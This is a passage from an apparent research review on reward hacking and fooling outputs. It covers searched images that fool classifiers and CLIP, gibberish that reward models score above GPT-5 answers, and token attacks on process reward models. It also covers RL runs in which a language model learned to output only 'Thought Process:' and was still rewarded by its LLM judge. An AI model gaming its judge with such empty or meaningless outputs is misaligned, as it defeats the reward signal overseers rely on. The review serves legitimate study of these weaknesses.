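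A high score for a chosen label is even harder to achieve when other labels are similar to it. An image that raises the raw scores for "Japanese spaniel" and "Blenheim spaniel" by the same amount gives neither a lead over the other. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their evolved images' low scores on ImageNet's many dog and cat labels. Their other explanation is that AlexNet was trained on more pictures of cats and dogs and therefore learned to recognise them better. Both could be true, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

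Even a chosen label was easy to produce on CIFAR-10 with access to the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues generated a noise image and moved it one step in the direction that raised the network's confidence in the chosen label. The network then gave that label at least 50% confidence in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten labels. The method always worked for frogs and trucks and worked least often for aeroplanes, at 24.7%. Plain noise had produced no trucks, so a label may be absent from a large random sample and still be easy to find by search.

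On this evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary method overkill, but said ImageNet might need it. They attributed the regular shapes in the evolved pictures to the encoding, and denied that such shapes are especially good at fooling a network. Their own demonstration used ten labels and a threshold of 50%, which is much less demanding than 99% on a thousand labels, and they expected their method to do worse as the number of labels grows.

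### Newer classifiers

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and two later networks: ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same general kind, and ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design also used in language models. They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black image. Each step changes one colour channel of one pixel to a random value and keeps the change if the network's confidence in the chosen label rises. After 50,000 steps, the result is a black image with scattered coloured dots. This search closely resembles the pixel-flipping search against the small linear judge in the theory above.

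The table gives the median confidence over a thousand labels.

| Search | Images scored per label | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, settings of 2014 | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterns, longer run | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Independent pixels, settings of 2014 | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Independent pixels, longer run | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
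| Dots on a black image | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet results under the old settings are close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%, so the experiment replicates. The larger budget and population raised AlexNet's median for independent pixels from 26% to nearly 100%. AlexNet's apparent resistance to static in 2014 was therefore mostly due to the limited search.

The dot images suggest that an image can fool a network without stripes or grids. Only between 1.3% and 3.6% of their pixels differ from plain black. On AlexNet and ResNet-50, however, the search fell far short of full confidence for a minority of labels. The medians do not reflect these failures, but they lowered the dot images' average confidence to 75.4% on AlexNet and 79.5% on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16 the average was 99.4%.

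Gupta, Adami and Dolson describe ViT-B/16 as the easiest of the three to fool. That holds for independent pixels and dots, but AlexNet gave higher confidence to the patterned images. Because the order changes with the search, it would be wrong to rank classifiers by their general resistance to fooling images. The results also don't cover the latest classifiers, since the ViT-B/16 design dates from 2020. They show that changing from convolutional networks to transformers did not remove the problem.

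### Models that match images with text

Many newer systems judge images without a fixed list of labels. CLIP, a model released in 2021, converts an image into one list of numbers and a caption into another. Its score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, with 1 for a perfect match. Search engines can use this score to find pictures for a query, and developers can use it to filter image collections. Even a picture and its correct caption usually score only about 0.3, which leaves a wide range of higher scores that real pictures hardly ever reach.

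Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match many captions at once. For captions c₁ to cₙ, they searched for

x* = argmax over x of [ min over k of s(x, cₖ) ],

where s is CLIP's score. Raising the lowest score prevents the search from finding an image that suits a few captions very well and neglects the rest.

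In experiments by Freiberger and colleagues, CLIP scored ten famous paintings between 0.27 and 0.33 against their own titles. A meaningless image found by gradient ascent from random pixels scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. A search engine that ranked images by these scores would place this image above the real painting in a search for any of the titles, including *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The researchers also ran an evolutionary search that needed only CLIP's scores. It searched the compact codes that an image decoder turns into pictures, and its best image scored only slightly higher than the paintings. A third search altered an existing photograph by up to 15 of 255 brightness levels per pixel and reached scores of 0.45 to 0.49. The result still looks like a photograph, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to a fooling output.

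The high scores also extended to captions not used in the search. The researchers optimised an image for 25 ImageNet labels by gradient ascent and compared its scores with those of real validation photographs. It outscored 99.9% of the photographs from those 25 labels and, on average, 87.3% of those from the other 975. The researchers attribute this to related meanings among the labels. To support this explanation, they optimised altered photographs for half of the words in a group, such as dogs or vegetables, and found that most of the other words in the group scored nearly as high. But they tested these images only within their own groups, so an image that scores well with almost any caption would have produced the same result.

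BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same type, also gave the altered photographs higher scores than real ones. A version of CLIP with a convolutional image network gave both kinds of photograph about the same scores.

The most recent experiment is in *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026), which applied the dot search to OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP, and to DINOv3, a 2025 model that compares images only with other images. Each image started as a white canvas, and the goal was to make it match one chosen target better than 999 others. For OpenCLIP, the targets were captions such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". For DINOv3, each target was the average of the model's number lists for 50 real photographs of the same thing.

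OpenCLIP ranked the target first for 94.1% of the dot images, although the search had changed only about 440 of the 150,528 colour values. The dot images scored 0.33 on average, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the target and 0.18 for the blank canvas. DINOv3 ranked the target first for 85.8% of the images. As a control, the researchers placed the same number of dots at random. The target ranked first for 0.1% of those images, which is chance level, so the success came from the search rather than the dots themselves.

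Success also depended on the starting background. OpenCLIP ranked the target first for only 35.3% of images that started from black, and success was at chance level when the search started from dense random noise. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also gradually blended the dot images into real photographs of the target. The score dropped sharply during blending and recovered only near the photograph. They take this as a sign that the two images reach a high score in different ways. The drop could also have occurred simply because blending fades the dots and destroys the plain background they depend on.

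The dot images made for OpenCLIP rarely work on other networks. DINOv3 ranked the target first for 0.6% of them, and even a second OpenCLIP model, which divides images into larger patches, did so for only 1.1%. The patterned images of 2014 transferred between network designs around 20% of the time, which suggests that they contained more of what different networks have in common. The dots seem to exploit details of one network. In a check on 64 targets, ordinary JPEG compression also lowered their success rate on OpenCLIP itself from 93.8% to 14.1%. The researchers compressed only finished images, so a search that included compression might find sturdier ones.

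Optimising against this type of model can also produce meaningful images. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimised images against three CLIP models at once and obtained varied pictures of the concepts they named. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same technique. It starts from plain grey and adds random shifts and noise throughout the search, so that a pattern that raises the score only in one exact position gains little. Unlike PicBreeder, which kept the drawing method but changed who selected the images, this technique uses an automatic judge and gets meaningful images by restricting the search.

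### Image reward models

Image reward models score generated pictures on how appealing they are or how well they match a request, and developers use the scores to improve image generators. Recent experiments with these models have produced distorted but still recognisable pictures. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), optimising only for an aesthetic score raised that score, while scores from two other reward models not used in the optimisation kept falling. The pictures developed cartoon-like flaws. *MIRA* (2025) describes high-scoring images with excessive contrast and colour.

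A generator can also get the content of the request wrong. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator optimised against the reward model HPSv3 was asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It added a person nobody had asked for, and the picture still scored highly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled writing in pictures that should contain no text. This is the closest example to meaningless output, although the writing is only one part of a picture.

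These generators had already learned to make pictures before the optimisation began, which may be why they did not start producing static. Their results therefore don't show whether the reward models would give static a high score. A search over individual pixels could test this, but no published experiment appears to have used one to find meaningless images that an image reward model, or a chatbot that accepts pictures, rates highly.

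## Controlled experiments on language reward models

Nobody seems to have searched for static that an image reward model rates highly, but Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable search on reward models for text. Meaningless outputs are harder to find with text, because a search for images can start from random pixels, whereas text usually comes from a trained language model, which starts out writing readable sentences. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to optimise such a model, can only reinforce outputs that the model happens to produce, so the model is likely to find longer or more flattering answers long before it produces a high-scoring string of gibberish.

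Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by scrambling the generator's text before the reward model scored it. A fixed table replaced each token with another, which turned the generator's sentences into a jumble of word fragments. The generator wrote several answers to each request, the reward model scored the scrambled versions, and training made the answers with above-average scores more likely. Because the table never changed, the generator could learn which of its tokens led to high scores after scrambling. It received no other feedback, so nothing rewarded it for making sense.

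The researchers tried two tables, one that came from a mismatch between the vocabularies of the generator and the reward model, and one that paired tokens at random. They targeted two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on the language model Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) rank the Llama-based model first and the Qwen-based model sixth in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models.

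The generators were trained on 10,000 requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. The test used 100 requests for random choices, facts, creative writing and opinions, taken from a different collection. Each generator answered every test request eight times. The percentages below are the shares of these outputs that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request.

| Outputs | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: above GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: above GPT-5 |
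|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained generator, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained generator, random pairing | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Only the differences between scores matter, so it means nothing that +33.64 is nearly double the GPT-5 average, as Zhang and colleagues describe it. For the five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the Llama-based model scored the repeated programming names 13.12 points above GPT-5's story. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead implies a 99.9998% probability that people would prefer the programming names. The Qwen-based model made a much smaller error for the same request, giving a different piece of gibberish a lead of 1.18 points, which corresponds to a probability of 76%.

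### Random tokens, untrained generators and shortened outputs

The random tokens in the table show that neither reward model gives high scores to just anything unfamiliar, whereas the digit network in the test by Goodfellow and colleagues confidently labelled plain noise. On the Llama-based model, the best of eight random outputs averaged only −2.33, while the worst of eight from the generator with mismatched vocabularies averaged +32.16.

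The high scores came from what the generator learned, not from scrambling alone. Before training, the generator with the random table averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below the average for random tokens, and only 9 of its 800 outputs beat GPT-5. Training raised the average to +43.78 while the table stayed fixed. The reward model's average scores for different kinds of unreadable text therefore span more than 60 points, and the GPT-5 average falls within that range.

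Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of length by cutting off the outputs made with mismatched vocabularies at intervals of 256 tokens and scoring the shortened versions. The shortest had negative average scores, and the averages for longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. At 1,792 tokens the average was about +7, below the GPT-5 average of +17.48. At the full 2,048 tokens it was above +30.

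This jump is evidence against the simplest way of applying the linear theory to text. If each repeated fragment added its own small amount to the score, the score should have risen steadily with length. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the learned patterns produce an extreme score only when the output is long enough.

The jump has other possible explanations. Training capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, so a generator that wrote outputs of that length was not trained to make shorter versions score well. Reward models of this type also usually compute their score at the last token, so the ending may matter more than the length. Scoring the last 256 tokens on their own would help separate these possibilities. Training another generator with a lower length limit would show whether short gibberish can score as high.

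### What the design leaves open

The controls support the claim that a search can find gibberish that these two reward models score above good answers. They do not show whether ordinary training would find it, because the scrambling made the search easier. It turned everything the generator wrote into unreadable text, whereas in ordinary training the reward model scores the generator's actual sentences. Developers commonly include a KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving away from the starting model and normally helps keep outputs readable. It cannot do so in this design, because the table makes the starting model's sentences unreadable too.

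Some of the outputs contain strings that stand for reserved tokens, which are placeholders that a language model's developers set aside in its vocabulary for later use. These tokens rarely or never appear in the ordinary text the model was trained on. In the printed answer to a question about life as a graduate student, one such string appears many times among scraps of several languages. That output scored +36.50, compared with +28.75 for GPT-5.

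If these strings cause much of the effect, a developer could remove most of the problem by deleting them before scoring. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test with the strings removed. Their description of the girl-and-dog output mentions programming names, punctuation and foreign fragments but no reserved strings, so the strings are probably not necessary for the effect. They could still have raised the scores of the outputs that contain them.

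The GPT-5 answers are a reasonable standard for quality, but they do not show how high readable text can score, because GPT-5 wrote them without training against these reward models. The same generator, trained without the scrambling table, might have found readable answers that score +30 or +40. Comparing its scores with those of the gibberish would show whether gibberish reaches scores that readable text cannot, or whether training against this reward model would raise the score of any kind of text above the reference.

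The study did not use human raters, who could have checked whether all 800 outputs in each test were as empty as the few it published. Both reward models belong to the same series, so the Qwen results show only that the weakness does not depend on Llama as the base model. Reward models from other developers would have to be tested separately.

### Searches against other reward models

No independent team appears to have repeated the scrambling experiment, but others have reached related results by different methods. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a reward model they had trained from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They took 100 requests from RewardBench 2 for which the reward model correctly scored one good answer above three rejected ones. They then edited each rejected answer in many small steps,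 keeping the highest-scoring versions, until it outscored the good answer or the search reached its step limit. They used neither a scrambling table nor a trained generator.

Inserting, deleting, duplicating and swapping characters or words succeeded against the reward model for 93.3% of the rejected answers and required only the model's scores. Token swaps chosen using gradients succeeded for 95.3%. Both methods tended to produce nonsensical text. A third method, which used another language model to suggest words that fit the context, succeeded for 99.3% and produced much more readable text, so nonsense was not necessary.

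Because these searches started from readable answers, the edited versions may retain some of the original content. They therefore provide weaker evidence about outputs with no content than Zhang and colleagues' gibberish does.

In a control by Tamber and colleagues, inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score in only 2.33% of cases. This is consistent with the random-token result and contrasts with text found by a search, which usually raised the score.

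Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. They took flawed solutions to competition problems and used gradients to find up to 100 extra tokens that would raise the score. On the smallest judge, Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the tokens raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same tokens raised the average for eight solutions that were not used in the search from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly linking words and formatting marks that added no meaning, and the solutions were still wrong.

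The paper's introduction presents scores above 0.9 as a consistent weakness, but only this judge, of the three tested, reached them. Scores from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter version rose from 0.287 to at most 0.352. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen family started at 0.658, and the best result with 100 added tokens was 0.437. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the Qwen judge resists the attack entirely, but the search may have been poor, since it ended below its starting point. This judge's overall score is also the lowest score of any step, so added text cannot compensate for a bad step that follows it.

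Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition problems, with the same Qwen judge's score as the reward and no scrambling. Within 100 training steps, the model was giving the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The judge scored it 1.0, and accuracy fell to 0%. The judge looks for the first wrong step, and this response contains none because it makes no mathematical claim. In a separate test, removing the question lowered this judge's scores by only 0.07 on average. Like the fooling outputs that Zhao and colleagues found with LLM judges, the response announces a solution and then stops.

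Training against Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter judge produced a different result. The score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%, and the model wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. When the researchers had such solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, their average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. A gradient-based search had found tokens that raised this judge's score to 0.954, but ordinary training produced readable text, so a judge can have a serious weakness without a particular training run exposing it.

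*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) examines more judges, using a method that searches readable text. It reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron reward model can reward gibberish in the middle of a long text.

 

Experiments on image reward models continue to produce degraded pictures rather than meaningless ones. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator trained against the reward model HPSv2 kept scoring higher, but from about step 160 its pictures became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed. Training against another reward model, UnifiedReward, pushed the pictures towards an unnatural dark style. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such failures to narrow scores, each of which measures one aspect of quality, such as visual appeal or agreement with the request. No one appears to have published a comparable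 search for meaningless sounds that a speech reward model rates highly.

### What a high benchmark rank implies

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 requests. For most of them, a judge scores four answers, one good and three faulty, and passes if it gives the good answer the highest score. A judge that guessed would pass 25% of the time. The Llama-based model that Zhang and colleagues attacked averages 84.1 over six categories, and the Qwen-based model averages 78.4.

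The faulty answers contain factual errors, break an instruction, get the mathematics wrong or miss the point of the request. Language models wrote most of them, and they read like attempts to answer. In the last category, the Llama-based model chose correctly 98.4% of the time. That result does not contradict its preference for programming names over a story, because the benchmark's off-topic answers are fluent replies to a slightly altered request, and no one searched for answers that this judge would overrate.

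A high benchmark rank is good evidence that a reward model can choose among ordinary answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from the same language model, on tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with their results on these tests at 0.87. An ordinary language model practically never produces high-scoring gibberish among its 16 answers, so this use does not expose a reward model's tendency to score some gibberish highly.

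Benchmark scores are much less closely linked to training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give worse results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model because they came from a different base model. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models.

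These training results measure how useful the finished language model is, so they are weak evidence about gibberish. Tamber and colleagues compared resistance to attack more directly in three Llama-based models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that ranks first. The 3-billion-parameter version was generally the hardest to fool, although it scores 74.7 on RewardBench 2, almost ten points below the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger models were also more likely to raise an answer's score after someone inserted an unrelated sentence. Three models are too few to establish that better-ranked judges are easier to fool, but they show that a higher-ranked model can be less resistant than a lower-ranked one in the same series.

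Adding a fixed list of gibberish to the benchmark would not close this gap. The two scrambling tables led to different gibberish against the same reward model, and a judge that rejects every string on a list may still accept strings that a new search would find. A test of resistance therefore needs a fresh search against each judge, and its result depends on how long the search runs. Tamber and colleagues showed the effect of search size with a retriever, a model that matches passages to search queries. In a small search, attacks succeeded much less often against a version trained to resist them than against the original, but most of that difference disappeared when the search had more steps and more candidates.

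## Observed training runs that ended in empty or unreadable output

Zhao and colleagues began studying LLM judges because one of their own training runs had failed. They were training a language model to answer questions, with a larger language model as the judge, and the answers shrank to almost nothing. This is the clearest published case of a training run producing outputs that fooled the judge when nobody was trying to fool it.

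The generator was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family about ten times as large. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and returned a reward of 1 or 0. Training made one pass through 30,000 questions, and the generator produced four responses to each. Partway through, the responses dropped to fewer than 30 tokens, out of an allowed 1,024, and the generator's KL divergence from the starting model surged.

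The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions from the same collection. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of them. Another 3.00% of the responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were variants of that sentence. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

### How a short answer takes over

Zhao and colleagues report how the run ended but not each step that led there. The likely sequence follows from their training method, REINFORCE, which raises the probability of a response in proportion to its reward. They also normalised the rewards, which usually means comparing each response's reward with the average of the others, so that responses above the average become more likely and those below it become less likely.

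Suppose the judge accepts 90% of responses that stop right after their opening words and 50% of real attempts (the 50% is invented for this example). Suppose also that the untrained model stops this early once in a thousand responses. The run drew 120,000 responses, so this would happen about 120 times even if training changed nothing.

At first, nearly all responses are real attempts, and the average reward is about 0.5. A bare opener earns 0.9 on average, so training makes openers more likely. Later batches then contain more openers to reinforce, so their growth starts slowly and speeds up. This fits the sharp fall in response length that Zhao and colleagues observed.

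The rising average also makes training discourage real attempts. Once half of all responses are openers, the average reward is 0.7. A real attempt still earns 0.5, so on average training now makes such attempts less likely, even though the model has become no worse at answering questions. A correct attempt earns at most 1, and an opener earns that nine times out of ten without risking a wrong calculation. When nearly all responses are openers, the generator produces too few real attempts for training to reinforce, so the run cannot recover.

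The run included a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.01. In the example, the probability that the generator gives the bare opener rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1. The penalty for this change is 0.01 × log 1,000, or about 0.07, while the gain in reward is 0.4.

The phrase "Thought Process:" may have come from the instructions. In a different test in the same paper, the researchers asked a model to solve a problem and "give your thought process". If the training questions included a similar request, the phrase would have been a natural way to begin an answer.

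This kind of training does not always end in collapse. Zhao and colleagues plot the failed run beside one that did not collapse. But Tiwari and colleagues saw the same failure with a different judge, a process reward model. They trained a generator against it to test the judge, and the generator also ended up announcing a step-by-step solution and stopping.

### Summaries trained past their best point

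Developers had seen a milder form of the problem years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model built from human comparisons of summaries as the judge. To test how far they could optimise against an early version of this reward model, they trained several generators with KL penalties of different strengths. Paid labellers then compared the results with human-written summaries.

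Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, the labellers liked them increasingly less than the reward model predicted. Eventually, its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries from a generator whose KL divergence from the starting model had reached about 250. A generator that far from the starting model typically gives its own summaries a probability some 10¹⁰⁸ times higher than the starting model would. All eight contain the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting", and six use "stubbornly" to criticise somebody. In one, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair, and the summary ends with a misspelt plea for help.

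The researchers describe these summaries as low in quality but say they still convey the rough gist of each post. That is true of the fridge summary but generous in another case, where the human summary is a complaint that a replacement at work watches Netflix all day. The generator wrote that an employee was putting off a replacement for personal reasons, and did not mention Netflix. Even so, a reader can usually tell what the post was about, so these are bad summaries rather than fooling outputs. The stock phrases, which appear whatever the post says, come closest to meaningless text.

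The reward models from this project could detect changes in meaning. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, and the two final reward models preferred the correct version 92.9% and 97.2% of the time. Over-optimisation can also happen with a fixed formula instead of a learned judge. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward models.

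### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring this rise and fall precisely takes many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these labels. A generator then trained against one of the smaller models. The gold judge scored the generator's answers during training, but these scores did not influence the training. In the terms used above, the small reward model is J, and the gold judge supplies a number for V.

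The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score over the starting model and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the decline sets in.

The gain peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero, which is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain there is βd. With the invented values α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.39, a KL divergence of about 55, and the gain is 0.74.

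| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.01 |
| 625 | 25 | −0.55 |

The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the value of d at the peak. So under this formula, whatever the constants, a generator has lost all its improvement by the time its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

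Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to one of 245 and raises the gain there from 0.74 to 1.25. Gao and colleagues found that β fell steadily as they used larger reward models, while α stayed nearly the same. Their 6-billion-parameter generator did not over-optimise more than their 1.2-billion-parameter one, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. More comparisons generally helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of data, a gap that Aouad and colleagues point out when they introduce their own model.

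The formula was fitted to the data without a theory behind it, and it cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues had stronger evidence for a different formula, R(d) = d(α − βd), which applies when a generator draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

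The fall in gold score reveals something about the judge's errors. Suppose the score is J = V + E, and that V and E are independent and follow bell curves. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(E)]

points of real quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The share may be small, but it is never negative, so errors of this kind can slow improvement but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those from which the reward model learned, where its score stops tracking quality.

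They also worked out what the formula implies for a judge that does not stay fixed. If developers retrain the reward model at equal intervals, so that k reward models each cover a distance of d/k, the gain becomes

R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k).

In the example, replacing the reward model once, halfway to d = 20, would raise the final gain from about 0 to about 1.4. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left testing these assumptions to later work.

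These results do not show whether the answers at the far end of the curve were meaningless. The gold judge is also a reward model, so gibberish that both judges scored highly would count as an improvement. In one printed example, the gold judge scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and the small reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about a pothole, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. All three answers are readable, as expected, because selection leaves the generator unchanged.

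### Image generators

Image generators are usually diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. *HPSv3++* (2026) lists seven methods, starting with *DDPO* (2023), for training them further on a judge's scores. It notes that these methods rely on a frozen judge, or reward model, while the generator's pictures move away from those the judge was trained on.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DDPO, describes over-optimisation as a common problem in which the generator drifts too far from its original pictures to be useful, but leaves studying the problem to others. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), Clark, Vicol and colleagues calculated how each of the generator's adjustable weights affected the judge's score and changed the weights to raise it. This is gradient ascent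 applied to the generator instead of to the pixels.

A generator trained on requests for 45 common animals, with a judge that rated beauty from 1 to 10, improved at first but later produced nearly the same high-scoring picture again and again. Training on CLIP's score also raised that score, but the pictures deteriorated after many steps. When the judge was a strawberry detector, pictures of a requested bowl of fruit contained more and more strawberries. In all three cases, the pictures still had identifiable content.

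Clark and colleagues came closest to producing meaningless pictures when they rewarded images that JPEG compresses badly. The reward measures the difference between a picture and its compressed copy, and fine, busy detail raises it. With long training, the pictures became strongly textured and lost recognisable content, and one showed an octopus with more than eight arms. But the reward is a simple formula used as a proxy for fine detail, which the pictures do contain, so they are weak evidence about judges meant to recognise objects or predict what people like.

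*VARD* (2025) reports the clearest case involving images. A generator optimised through the reward's gradients without a KL penalty lost the ability to draw what the prompt asked for and produced "texture-like noise patterns". The researchers also found that, without the penalty, pictures tended to lose fidelity as the reward increased. This is a single illustration in a paper that proposes a method with a KL penalty, so it shows little more than that such a collapse can happen.

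Other recent work mostly describes milder damage. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that models of human preference lead generators to repeat the same styles, colours and layouts. Rewards that check a specific property of the image do more harm, causing missing backgrounds and repeated structures. Runs with and without a KL penalty looked alike once they reached similar scores. Gao and colleagues found the same in text, where the penalty acted much like stopping training early. *PAST* (2026) lists distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns, and *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns.

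Researchers disagree about whether the judge causes the pictures to look alike. Clark and colleagues regard the sameness as a sign of deficient rewards. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it follows from maximising the average score, whatever the judge. That argument is sound as far as it goes, because if a perfect judge gives one lion picture 8.0 and another 7.9, a generator that maximises the average will draw only the first. Sameness among pictures for a single request is therefore not evidence of a faulty judge, but a loss of content is, because a perfect judge would give it a lower score. Giving the same answer to thousands of different questions, as in the run of Zhao and colleagues, is also evidence of a faulty judge, because no answer is correct for all of them.

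### Empty output and worse output

Most of these runs ended in output that was worse but still had content. The bare openers are fooling outputs, and the noise patterns in *VARD* probably are too.

One plausible reason for the difference is how much the generator's output had to change. "Thought Process:" is the beginning of an ordinary answer, so a language model only has to stop early to produce it. Gibberish of the kind Zhang and colleagues found requires a much larger change, and training first reaches readable texts that score well, such as Stiennon and colleagues' complaints about stubborn landlords.

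Gradients could give the generator a shortcut to high scores, because they indicate which changes would raise the score even when the generator has never produced a high-scoring picture. That might explain the noise patterns in *VARD*, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Clark and colleagues also used gradients and mostly obtained recognisable pictures. Nobody appears to have trained the same generator against the same judge with and without gradients to see which run's pictures lose their content first.

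### Why these cases give no failure rate

The published cases do not show how often training runs collapse, because they do not include a count of all comparable runs. Zhao and colleagues wrote about their run because it collapsed. Developers whose runs go well have no reason to report that the answers stayed meaningful, which makes collapse look more common than it is. Developers whose runs fail may also change a setting, start again and never mention the failure, which makes collapse look rarer.

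General statements in the literature do not show how often training runs end in empty or unreadable output. *GARDO* (2025) calls the training of image generators "highly susceptible" to reward hacking, and *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) says that researchers have observed it repeatedly. Neither statement gives a number of runs, and both cover every kind of exploited score, from oversaturated colours to pure noise.

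Gao and colleagues did many training runs under controlled conditions, but they recorded average gold scores and did not count unreadable answers. To estimate how often training ends in empty or unreadable output, researchers would have to fix the generator, judge and settings, repeat the training with different random seeds, and have people read every run's final outputs. Even then, the estimate would apply only to that combination. If the judge in the worked example had accepted bare openers 40% of the time instead of 90%, it would have favoured real attempts, and the same training would have made the openers rarer.

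## Audits of judges in use

Researchers auditing judges choose worthless replies in advance rather than optimising them, give them to many judges and count how often each judge accepts them. Every acceptance is an error. Because the researchers know how many replies they submitted, they can calculate an error rate, which published training failures cannot provide.

The collapsed training run in which the generator learned to answer "Thought Process:" led to the largest audit of LLM judges. Zhao and colleagues tested whether other judges would also accept such answers, using ten replies: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word for "solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Twelve judges compared each reply with the reference answers to 18,252 questions from five collections. Three cover mathematics: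 GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (problems from a difficult American competition). The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover general subjects.

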